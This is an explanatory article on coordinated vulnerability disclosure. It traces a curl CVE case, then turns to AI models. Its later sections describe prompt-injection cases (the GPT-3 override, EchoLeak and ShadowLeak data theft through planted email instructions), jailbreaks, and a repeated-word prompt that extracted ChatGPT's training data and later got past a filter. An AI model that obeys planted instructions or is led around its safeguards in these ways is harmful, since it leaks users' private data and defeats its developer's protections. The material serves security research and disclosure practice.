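# Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities in AI models

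## What is coordinated vulnerability disclosure?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a computer security practice in which someone who discovers a flaw in a product tells the party that can fix it, gives that party time to act, and then makes the flaw public. The practice developed for ordinary software, and AI companies now apply versions of it to their models. In this field, a flaw is any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or unwanted effects. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone with bad intent could exploit.

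The person or group that discovers a vulnerability, known as the finder, has to decide whom to tell, when to publish and how much detail to give. A private report to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) may go unanswered for months. Early publication warns both users and attackers. Full technical detail lets other researchers check the claim, but it also lets anyone repeat the attack. The CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, describes this process as a loop in *Why this guide*. The finder repeatedly decides how to act on the discovery and whom to inform next, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell.

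### One bug, from report to update

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and many other applications contain its code. On March 8, 2026 Daniel Wade reported a mistake in the way curl handled SMB, a protocol for sharing files across a network. When a program made a second SMB request to the same host, curl read from a piece of memory that it had already released. Other data might have landed there in the meantime, and curl could then have sent that data out over the network. Programmers call this kind of mistake a "use after free".

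curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described what happens to such a report. It arrives through HackerOne, a commercial reporting platform, and only the finder and curl's security team can see it. That team then had seven members. It had received almost 600 reports in a little over six years, and on average someone answered within the first hour. Next comes triage, the sorting of real problems from mistaken ones, which takes anything from hours to several days. Most reports fail at this stage: the team closes them, or moves them to the public bug list if they describe an ordinary bug with no security angle.

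When a report proves valid, the finder and the maintainers work out together what triggers the bug and what an attacker could gain from it. They agree on a severity and draft a first patch. Because curl's code is public, an attentive reader could infer the vulnerability from the patch. The team accepts this risk for flaws of low or medium severity and adds the patch to the public code without mentioning security. For more severe flaws, it waits until about 48 hours before the release to add the patch. Of about eighty vulnerabilities the team confirmed over about five years, it rated only two above medium.

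The SMB bug followed this path at unusual speed. Stefan Eissing wrote the patch, and the team rated the flaw "Medium". On March 8, the day of the report, curl reserved the identifier CVE-2026-3805 for it, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-3805* (2026), a copy of the official record. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier gives one publicly disclosed vulnerability a name that vendors, scanning tools and government databases can all use. The same day, the team alerted the Linux distributions, the groups that package curl into complete operating systems. They normally get about a week's notice, but this time they got three days.

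On March 11 the project released the fixed version, 8.19.0, with an advisory, curl's *CVE-2026-3805* (2026). The advisory lists the vulnerable versions, the code change that introduced the bug, the names of the finder and patcher, and three remedies in order of preference: upgrade, apply the patch by hand, or stop using SMB transfers. Ubuntu, a popular Linux distribution, announced its own fixed packages the same day in *USN-8084-1 curl vulnerabilities* (2026). According to that notice, Ubuntu users can usually get the fix through a standard system update.

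Even a bug this small produced disagreement about how bad it was. curl's maintainers called the risk minimal because an attacker would find the bug extremely hard to abuse on purpose. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-3805* (2026) shows a score of 7.5, or "High". That score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a vulnerability's technical features from 0 to 10 to help people with many repairs waiting choose which to do first. CVSS measures severity and is "not a measure of risk", according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US standards agency NIST. This probably explains part of the disagreement, because the maintainers were judging how likely an attack was.

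People also disagree about whether something is a vulnerability. *A CVE dispute* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how one finder challenged curl's refusal to assign a CVE identifier to a reported issue. MITRE, the American non-profit where the CVE system began, reviewed the case and sided with curl in June 2026, deciding that the issue was a bug and would not get an identifier.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and the deadline

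The institutions behind this routine date from November 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet and hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). Two researchers spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the universities trying to stop it. Afterwards one of them, Scherlis, proposed a standing team for the next attack. DARPA (1988), the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Computer Emergency Response Team that December, with its coordination center at Carnegie Mellon. The agency reasoned that computer systems had become too varied for any single organisation to keep all the necessary expertise in house.

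Vulnerabilities did not get shared names for another decade. Until 1999, the CVE Program explains, separate databases had no common naming convention, and comparing the output of two security tools took a lot of work. The public CVE list opened that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*.

People still disagreed about when a finder should publish. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything for everyone as early as possible. In 2001 Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response center, called the open publication of vulnerabilities "information anarchy" and wanted researchers to keep the details to themselves. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier portrayed Microsoft as leading a campaign to restrict this information.

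The best-known defence of full disclosure is Schneier's (2007) *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. Schneier argued that secrecy protects users only if attackers cannot find the flaw themselves and companies will spend money repairing secret flaws. He thought neither condition held. Companies have little financial incentive to fix such flaws, in his view, because most of the harm falls on users. A vendor therefore treats a vulnerability as a public relations problem, and publication makes that problem worse until a patch is the cheapest solution.

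Schneier supported this by describing how disclosure had changed. At first, researchers sent details to companies privately, and the companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Then researchers announced that a flaw existed without giving details, and companies dismissed it as "theoretical". He said companies began fixing flaws only when researchers published everything. This is a participant's recollection without figures, but the incentive he described is plausible.

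The magazine that ran Schneier's essay also ran a rebuttal by the security specialist Marcus Ranum. According to a summary posted to a security mailing list (smcalearney, 2007, *seeking comments on disclosure articles*), Ranum argued that disclosure was a marketing ploy by vendors and had fostered a "grey-market economy in exploits". *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture* (Rich, 2007) objects on more practical grounds that most users have neither the time nor the skill to protect themselves, so they depend on the vendor for a solution even when they know about a flaw. If a finder publishes before telling the vendor, attackers can use the information at once, while most users gain very little. This objection is strong where a patch is the only remedy, but weaker where users can switch off the faulty feature, as they could with curl's SMB transfers.

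The compromise was to give the vendor time to fix a vulnerability before the finder published it. Supporters called this "responsible disclosure", and Microsoft later pressed for the more neutral word "coordinated". Schneier accepted the arrangement only as long as finders were really prepared to publish, because the threat of publication, he wrote, then works almost as well as publication itself.

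A fixed deadline makes the threat of publication routine. The time between notifying the vendor and publishing is called the disclosure window. It is most commonly 90 days, largely because of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. Under the policy that Willis (2025) set out for the team, a vendor has 90 days to produce a fix. If it does, Project Zero withholds the details for up to 30 more days so that users can install the update. Since July 2025, the team has also announced the vendor and product involved within about a week of each report, without technical details. The announcement is meant for companies further down the supply chain, such as a phone maker that has to build a chip maker's fix into its own update. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on vendors but thought that an alert with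 no indication of severity could cause needless panic.

Google Project Zero's public log, *Reporting Transparency*, gives some idea of how well the team's deadline works. On November 3, 2026, it listed 57 closed reports from that year, with fix times between 0 and 101 days. Only three took longer than 90 days. Another six reports had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them for Google's own Android and Pixel products. The log has no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, so it cannot show how much the deadline speeds up fixes.

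AI tools that find bugs in ordinary software have now called the 90-day window into question. Himanshu Anand, an analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that finders should push for shorter windows. When he reported a critical flaw in an online shop, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. With a language model's help, he turned a published patch for React, a framework for building websites, into a working attack in half an hour. In a third case, the finder of a Linux flaw had negotiated five days of silence, but other people found and published the same class of flaw within hours. Three cases picked by an advocate cannot establish how often this happens, but they do bear on the assumption, which Schneier attacked in 2007, that a flaw stays secret as long as its finder keeps quiet. *Vulnerability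 Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reposts an abstract by Melissa Hathaway, who instead calls for nationally and internationally coordinated patching and investment in automated repair.

Two international standards address the vendor's side of the process. The current edition of ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) covers how vendors disclose vulnerabilities in their products and services. ISO/IEC 30111 (IEC, 2019) covers how they investigate and fix the vulnerabilities that finders report.

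Bug bounties, standing offers to pay for valid reports, gave finders another reason to go to the vendor first. In 2009 three prominent researchers declared "No More Free Bugs", arguing that companies were profiting from unpaid work, and paid programmes became common over the following years. Payment also attracts reports from people who have found nothing. LWN reported that curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because of the volume of worthless AI-written reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had first tried a form that asked whether the sender had used AI, but people answered it honestly for only three or four reports.

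### Language models and how they fail

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Its developer, the organisation that trains it, runs enormous amounts of text through a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good. These numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves, and no programmer writes them by hand.

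People get access to a model in two ways. With hosted access, the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) stay on a company's computers, and users send in text and receive a reply. The company can alter the model or close an account at any time. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. In both cases, other businesses, known as deployers, may run the model or build products on it.

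Safeguards are any measures developers take against harmful use of their models. For instance, they train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Most vulnerabilities that finders report in models are of three kinds.

- A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a school offers a maths tutor that must never hand over finished answers. A pupil asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads out the answer sheet, and the tutor writes the play, answers included.
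- In a **prompt injection**, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. A traveller asks an assistant to compare three hotels. One hotel's web page contains a line, in white letters on a white background, telling AI systems to rank it first, and the assistant does so.
- **Data extraction** means getting a model to reveal text that it memorised in training, or information about its own parameters. A user might get a model to recite an old village newsletter word for word, with the editor's telephone number at the bottom.

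A different party is harmed in each case. The pupil's attack harms the school. The traveller gets bad advice despite doing nothing wrong. The newsletter's editor is harmed too, but may never have used a language model.

### What the software process assumes

Ubuntu's users received a finished update three days after Wade's report because the bug met four conditions that the standard process assumes.

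The software had an identifiable owner, the curl project, which had a private channel for reports, people who read them, and the authority to change the code.

A second SMB request to the same host triggered the defect, so the security team could reproduce it themselves and trace it to a single change in the code.

The patch removed the bug and left the rest of the program intact. Every copy of version 8.19.0 is free of that bug.

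According to Willis, a vulnerability is over for a user only when the update is on that user's device, however early the vendor wrote the patch. Outsiders can see less of this step than of any other. For 46 of the 57 closed reports in its 2026 log, Project Zero could not give a date on which the fix had reached even one user's device.

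## Why does the software process fit AI models poorly?

A company that hosts a language model controls every running copy, so it can deliver a repair faster than curl's maintainers can. The software process fits poorly at the earlier steps, because the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, people disagree about which behaviour counts as a flaw, and most repairs leave some variants of an attack working.

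Every hosted model has an identifiable owner, but the owner may not provide a way to report a vulnerability. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 vendors and found that 36% provided no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Someone who finds a jailbreak may therefore report it to a security team whose policy doesn't mention the model's behaviour.

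Fixes are easier to deliver for hosted models than for ordinary software, because users get the developer's changes without installing anything. Developers cannot do this with open weights. The CERT Coordination Center, in *What Does Success Mean in CVD?*, calls deploying fixes without any action by users "a rare engineering feat". But Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users usually cannot see which version of a hosted model they are using, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem once the company has repaired it.

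### Attacks that work only sometimes

The software that runs a language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random from those the model predicts are likely, which makes the writing more varied. An early pick affects everything after it, so the same question can get a refusal the first time and an answer the second.

Suppose an attack succeeds in 5% of attempts. An attacker can keep trying until it works, but a security team that tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no success and might close a valid report. After a repair, the team would need about 60 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate had fallen below 5%.

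A single bad output is also weaker evidence of a flaw than a crash in ordinary software, because people expect models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one message is of little use, and even thousands of missed messages may lead only to an update of the training data. A report describing an easy way to get past the filter is much more valuable. They add that a developer may find even one instance of some outputs unacceptable, so no single threshold suits every case.

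The developer also has to know exactly what the finder tested. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Of these details, most of the reporting systems asked in a standard way only for the model's name.

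### Defect or intended behaviour?

When MITRE settled the dispute over curl, it had to decide whether a bug was also a vulnerability. With AI models, people often disagree about whether anything has gone wrong at all. The CVE definition requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that explains a forbidden subject may not meet this definition, since it keeps running normally and may not have leaked anyone's data.

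Whether an output is a flaw also depends on what the model is for. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which came with a detailed account of its intended use, with a model from the French company Mistral that other businesses were supposed to adapt and build into their own systems. The same output could be a flaw in Llama 2 but acceptable in Mistral's model.

Bias is harder to judge. If a company promises an unbiased hiring model and the model's results differ slightly from the demographic split, the company has, strictly speaking, broken its promise, but the error may be within industry standards. A finder's examples may also be a skewed selection. Only the company can check this against its full data, so it could reject a sound report on statistical grounds that nobody else can verify.

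Companies differ in how they separate safety problems from security vulnerabilities. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes. According to SecurityBrief UK's *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks* (2026), OpenAI opened a second bounty in March 2026 for safety problems that may not qualify as traditional vulnerabilities. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the safety and security programmes, which suggests that the company does not expect finders to classify every case correctly.

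### Why variants survive a repair

Unlike curl's SMB bug, a model's misbehaviour rarely comes from one faulty line that someone can correct, because training adjusts all the weights together. The developer of the school's maths tutor could train it to refuse plays about answer sheets, but pupils might get around this by asking for a song, a letter or the same play in Welsh.

AI models were hard to fix even before chatbots. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes a competition to protect image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows, from subtle patterns of noise that cause mistakes. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Attacks of the same type still succeeded more than half the time. Protecting against one attack can also make another easier. For example, a defence that stops people from hiding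 a tank in an image may make it easier to fake a tank where there is none.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both data and instructions as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In an older attack called SQL injection, someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent that attack by strictly separating data from instructions. Because language models lack this separation, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, according to ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025).

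Specialists disagree about how far this pessimism should extend to jailbreaks. Google has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. But research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. The two positions are compatible if companies can fix each reported jailbreak while many others remain.

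Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, are consistent with this. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that safeguards had improved but AISI could bypass them in some way on every system it tested. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that because defenders cannot prevent all attacks, they should aim to make them harder, riskier and more expensive.

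### What a developer can change in a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model has six main options. In the table, system instructions are the standing text that a model receives before a user's message, and an API is the interface that other programs use to send requests to the model.

| Repair | Speed | Coverage | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Slow, because the developer must train and test a new version | Can change responses to many phrasings, but attackers may find others | Costs money and may weaken other abilities or cause needless refusals |
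| Classifiers | Fairly fast once the developer has examples | Can block a family of similar attacks, but may miss disguised ones | Block some legitimate requests and add computing costs |
| Changed system instructions | Very fast | Weak, because an attacker may persuade the model to ignore them | Can alter answers in unrelated conversations |
| API limits | Fast | Work against attacks that need many requests or detailed outputs | Restrict honest customers too |
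| Account bans | Fast once the developer identifies the attacker | Stop one account, while the attack still works from others | Can shut out researchers |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | Stops every attack through the company's service | Takes the model away from everyone |

Retraining can mean starting again with corrected data or training the existing model a little further. Starting again is expensive. Lohn and Hoffman report that OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3, its main language model at the time, and decided it was not serious enough to justify spending an estimated $4.6 million on retraining. Further training costs less, but it mostly teaches the model when not to use an ability it still has. Methods meant to remove the ability often only hide it and can damage other abilities.

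Classifiers avoid some of this trouble because they are separate from the model, so the developer can update them without changing the model's weights. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities while testing the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement of usage policies and the training of its classifiers. Using several measures makes sense because each catches attacks that another may miss.

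The first CVE for a problem caused by a machine learning model concerned an email filter run by the security company Proofpoint. The filter revealed its scores, and an attacker could collect enough of them to build a copy of the filter and practise against it. According to Cattell and colleagues, the mitigation involved limiting the information that the API gave out. Such a limit deals with copying, but it would do little against a jailbreak that needs only one message and an ordinary reply.

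Withdrawing the model is the only option here that reliably stops every variant, but it is hard to justify for most flaws. A model has been withdrawn under government pressure at least once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

### A flaw that never gets a fix

CERT/CC has a formal way to show what the lack of a complete repair does to disclosure. In a 2021 report, Householder and Spring modelled the life of a vulnerability as six events:

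- **V**: the vendor learns of the vulnerability.
- **F**: a fix is ready.
- **D**: the fix reaches users' systems.
- **P**: the public learns of the vulnerability.
- **X**: someone publishes an exploit, which is a working attack.
- **A**: someone observes attacks.

Six events can occur in 720 orders, but CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* excludes most of them with three rules. The first is that the vendor must know about the vulnerability before it can prepare a fix, and the fix must exist before anyone can deploy it. This alone cuts the number to 120. The second is an assumption that vendors know at least as much as the public, so vendor awareness (V) comes before public awareness (P) or immediately after it. The third is that a published exploit informs the public, so public awareness comes before the exploit's publication (X) or immediately after it. Together,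 the rules leave 70 possible histories.

CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* sets out 12 desired orderings. Nine put each of V, F and D before each of P, X and A. The other three put P before X, P before A, and X before A. CERT/CC prefers X before A because attackers have a greater advantage when attacks start before defenders have seen the exploit, but this does not mean that people ought to publish exploits.

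The best history, V-F-D-P-X-A, satisfies all 12 orderings, and the worst, A-X-P-V-F-D, satisfies none. The curl project can rarely achieve the best one, because most users must hear about a vulnerability before they install the update, which puts P before D. Its best realistic history is V-F-P-D-X-A, which satisfies 11. The developer of a hosted model can satisfy all 12 because it can deploy a fix before telling anyone. Deploying a fix before the public knows about the vulnerability is otherwise unusual. CERT/CC calculates that it would happen in fewer than 1 in 25 histories if the events occurred at random within the rules.

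Now suppose the flaw is a prompt injection for which no fix exists. F and D never happen, so the six orderings that begin with F or D cannot be achieved. The finder and developer can satisfy only the other six, however well they behave: V before P, X and A; P before X and A; and X before A.

This case falls outside the 70 histories because each of them contains all six events. The nearest equivalent is a fix that arrives after every other event except its own deployment. Twelve of the 70 histories end this way. The best of them, V-P-X-A-F-D, satisfies six orderings and ranks 18 on CERT/CC's scale, where 1 is the worst and 62 the best. For comparison, CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* found that Microsoft had a fix ready before the public knew for 97% (2,610 of 2,694) of the vulnerabilities it patched between 2017 and 2020.

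A disclosure window normally allows time for a fix to be ready (F) and deployed (D) before the public learns of the vulnerability (P). If there will never be a fix, a longer wait doesn't help with this. It is still better to tell the developer before the public, and to warn the public before anyone publishes a working attack.

Partial repairs don't fit the model easily. If a classifier stops nine variants in ten, the developer might say that F has happened and record a good result, although the tenth still works. The model also tracks only the order of events, so a fix that precedes an attack by an hour scores the same as one that precedes it by a year.

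Lohn and Hoffman reached a similar view about machine learning in general. They wanted disclosures to emphasise mitigations over patches, and to inform users as well as vendors, because users often have to decide how much risk to accept. More controversially, they wanted finders to provide more working exploits. They argued that security teams would need these to test their own systems, and that attacks on machine learning were too unreliable to be much use to criminals. That judgement was reasonable in 2022, when many of the attacks involved carefully altered images, but it fits today's jailbreaks poorly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, and that a recent universal jailbreak made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

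### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a proposal by Cattell and colleagues, mainly addresses disputes about what counts as a flaw and how to prove it. It covers bias and other failures that can happen without an attacker.

The process starts with a model card, a document that describes a model and its intended uses. Vendors would extend the card to cover the whole system, including any classifiers around the model, and add a statement of intent and a statement of scope. The statement of intent gives the system's purpose, with measurements where possible. One example in the paper is a malware detector that flags 0.1% of harmless files and misses 10% of malicious ones. The statement of scope lists known problems that the vendor cannot or will not solve within a year.

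Suppose a language model can produce hate speech, as documented in its model card. The vendor adds a classifier and states in the complete system's card that the system blocks hate speech. A finder who gets hate speech through the complete system can then report a flaw, because the behaviour contradicts the vendor's statement.

The finder submits the inputs, the outputs and an explanation of how they conflict with the card. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the problem is in scope and violates the stated intent. The vendor can ask for more data or reject the report because the samples are unrepresentative. After a rejection, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential company data without making it public.

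Automated verification is meant to reduce the work of checking a report. Software reruns the submitted samples to check that the problem exists. After accepting a report, the vendor adds the samples to its internal tests and reruns them periodically, because a problem that disappears from one version can return in a later one.

People use general-purpose models in ways their developers never listed. Under a "common use" clause, once a certain share of users adopts a new use, the vendor has to add it to the card, and finders can report flaws in it. The paper doesn't specify that share.

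CVE disputes already have a route of appeal, as the curl case showed, but MITRE applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product. The new panel would judge each system against its own card. This is an improvement for behaviour that is acceptable in one product and harmful in another, but it also gives vendors a reason to promise very little. For instance, one of the paper's example scope statements describes a language model with no protections and declares prompt injections out of scope. The common use clause could limit such exclusions, but probably only if someone other than the vendor sets the threshold.

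Automated verification is also limited because rerunning the submitted samples only tests whether those inputs still work. A model can pass this test and still be vulnerable to a reworded attack. Cattell and colleagues planned to try the whole process at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference, with real vendors and independent adjudicators. Their paper describes the trial's design but gives no results, so the case for the proposal rests on its reasoning.

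### The British approach: "From bugs to bypasses"

The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, a 2025 blog post written with the NCSC, stays closer to existing practice. It considers how far ordinary vulnerability disclosure can help with "safeguard bypasses", which include jailbreaks, and discusses programmes that accept reports of bypasses with or without payment. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the advice draws on the NCSC's disclosure toolkit and on the institute's experience of testing safeguards and judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

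Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies broadly welcomed such programmes. They thought outside reports could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release. But they warned that sorting and managing the reports could be a lot of work, and that a developer needs sound basic security first. The developer should define the programme's scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before opening it to the public, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers.

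Cattell and colleagues also want a clear scope and reproducible reports, but they would add new institutions and include problems such as bias. Developers would have less to do under the British advice, and it would be easier to adopt. However, it leaves many questions for further research, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model is used, how to handle attacks that transfer between models, and how developers should mitigate reported weaknesses.

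### Ordinary bugs around the model

One objection is that most reported "AI vulnerabilities" are ordinary bugs in the software around a model, and the old process already works for them. Cattell and colleagues cite CVEs for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries for building models, and for LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other programs. The NCSC warns about Pickle, a file format for storing models that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. It gives the conventional advice to use a safer format, download from trusted sources and install security updates.

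It is harder to establish whether such bugs are the majority. Cattell and colleagues give examples without counting them, and the CVE list would be a biased sample because its definition of a vulnerability favours conventional bugs. For example, when researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note, but the flaw never received a CVE identifier.

Many cases also combine a conventional bug with a weakness in the model. Burges Salmon describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. The attack combined traditional security flaws with hijacking of the AI agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Repairing a conventional flaw can stop this kind of attack even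 if the model can still be hijacked, so finders and developers have good reason to look for one first, but a text-only jailbreak has no conventional flaw to repair.

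## How have past model vulnerabilities been disclosed and fixed?

Most cases published since 2022 began like the curl report, with a private notice followed by a wait. They differ in how much the developer could fix during the wait.

### Prompt injection in GPT-3 and Copilot

On May 3, 2022, Jon Cefalu, of the AI security company Preamble, found that a user's text could override the programmer's instructions in applications built on GPT-3. He emailed OpenAI the same day. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggested ways to reduce the risk on May 19, but its timeline lists no fix.

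In September, Riley Goodside showed the same weakness on Twitter. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, Selvi (2022) credits Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with making the problem public. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 352*, Twitter users hijacked Remoteli.io's GPT-3 bot on September 15 and made it post whatever they wanted. Preamble published its report on September 22, 142 days after sending it. In a comment on Schneier's (2022) *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems*, Cefalu explained that the issue had been in the news all month and that people had begun to use the attack.

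A 90-day disclosure window would have ended on August 1, about six weeks before the hijacking. Publishing on that date might have warned the bot's owner, although it would also have shown the hijackers what to try. OpenAI's customers probably gained very little from the extra weeks of delay, because no fix was on the way.

Three years later, prompt injection put company data at risk. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Aim Labs, a team at Aim Security, found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot later retrieved that email to help answer a question, it followed the instructions, collected other data and sent it out inside a web request. The employee did not have to click on anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak.

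Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. It fixed the flaw in its own hosted service, so customers had nothing to install, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

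The fix still took about four months, perhaps because EchoLeak got past several defences. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions and then got around a measure that removed suspicious links.

Microsoft had already fixed a similar leak in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack from February 2024 that began with a phishing email and made Copilot hide data from the user's inbox in a link, which the victim then had to click. Microsoft fixed it that July. Six months later, Aim Labs reported a version that needed no click.

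The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In his account, such attacks need a system that can read private data, reads text from an attacker, and can send data out. Removing any one of these abilities can stop the theft even if the model still follows planted instructions, but each new product can combine all three again. In June 2025 researchers reported ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a user's Gmail account and send out what it found. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own network might not have detected the theft. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in early August.

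### Training data and the repeated word

Milad Nasr discovered the best-known data extraction attack by accident. On July 11, 2023, while working on another paper, Nasr noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt involved repeating a word. Nasr's team didn't understand why until July 31, when they found that long stretches of the output matched a public collection of training text. They sent OpenAI a draft paper on August 30 and published it 90 days later, on November 28, according to their blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*.

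*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5, a model then available through ChatGPT, by asking it to repeat a single word endlessly. The model repeated the word, often several hundred times, and then began producing unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but some of it matched web pages word for word.

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team needed another way to distinguish memorised text from invented text. They merged four public datasets into nine terabytes of internet text and searched it for exact matches with the model's output of at least 50 tokens (about 38 words). Tokens are the short units in which a model reads and writes. To choose this length, the team compared one of the datasets with news articles published after it was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer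 than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure to be safe.

For $200, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data from ChatGPT, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and found memorised examples in 16.9%. The model had probably memorised more than they could confirm, because the nine terabytes of text they used for comparison did not cover all of OpenAI's training data. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, compared with 70 in their own dataset.

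Standard tests had missed nearly all of this memorised text. When the team prompted GPT-3.5 with random snippets from Wikipedia, only 0.02% of its output was memorised, compared with 0.85% for a similar model without the same chat training. The chat training had made the model look safe by hiding what it had memorised, and the repeated word exposed about 150 times as much.

Several other people came across the same behaviour in early August, before OpenAI had received the draft. The attack was therefore no longer fully secret, but these people did not realise that the strange text was training data, which was the most damaging part of the discovery.

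OpenAI's fix was a filter that blocked prompts repeating a single token. Around the time of publication, 404 Media tried the attack on ChatGPT and got a refusal, according to its article *Google Researchers Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported that the attack still had an effect on GPT-3.5 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This suggests that OpenAI had changed the service around the model, and that the change had not reached every place where customers could use the same model.

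Nasr's team had warned that such a filter would stop only one exploit. The underlying vulnerability, they wrote, was that the model had memorised a lot of text and could depart from its usual chat behaviour. Other attacks might exploit this without relying on a repeated word.

### The filter's gaps

The first gap in the filter appeared within six weeks. Dropbox, a file-storage company, used OpenAI's models in its products and tested them in its security reviews. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how Dropbox engineers got past the filter in January 2024 by repeating a phrase of more than one token. GPT-3.5 produced documentation for a programming tool, and GPT-4, a newer model that the 2023 paper had not attacked, produced a passage from the Book of Genesis.

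These are only two examples, and the biblical text is so common online that it reveals nothing private, but they were enough for OpenAI to confirm the vulnerability. Dropbox reported it on January 24, and OpenAI asked for a 90-day window. By January 29 the filter also blocked repeated phrases. OpenAI then let Dropbox publish early, on March 19. The process was much faster than the EchoLeak repair, probably because OpenAI only had to widen an existing filter.

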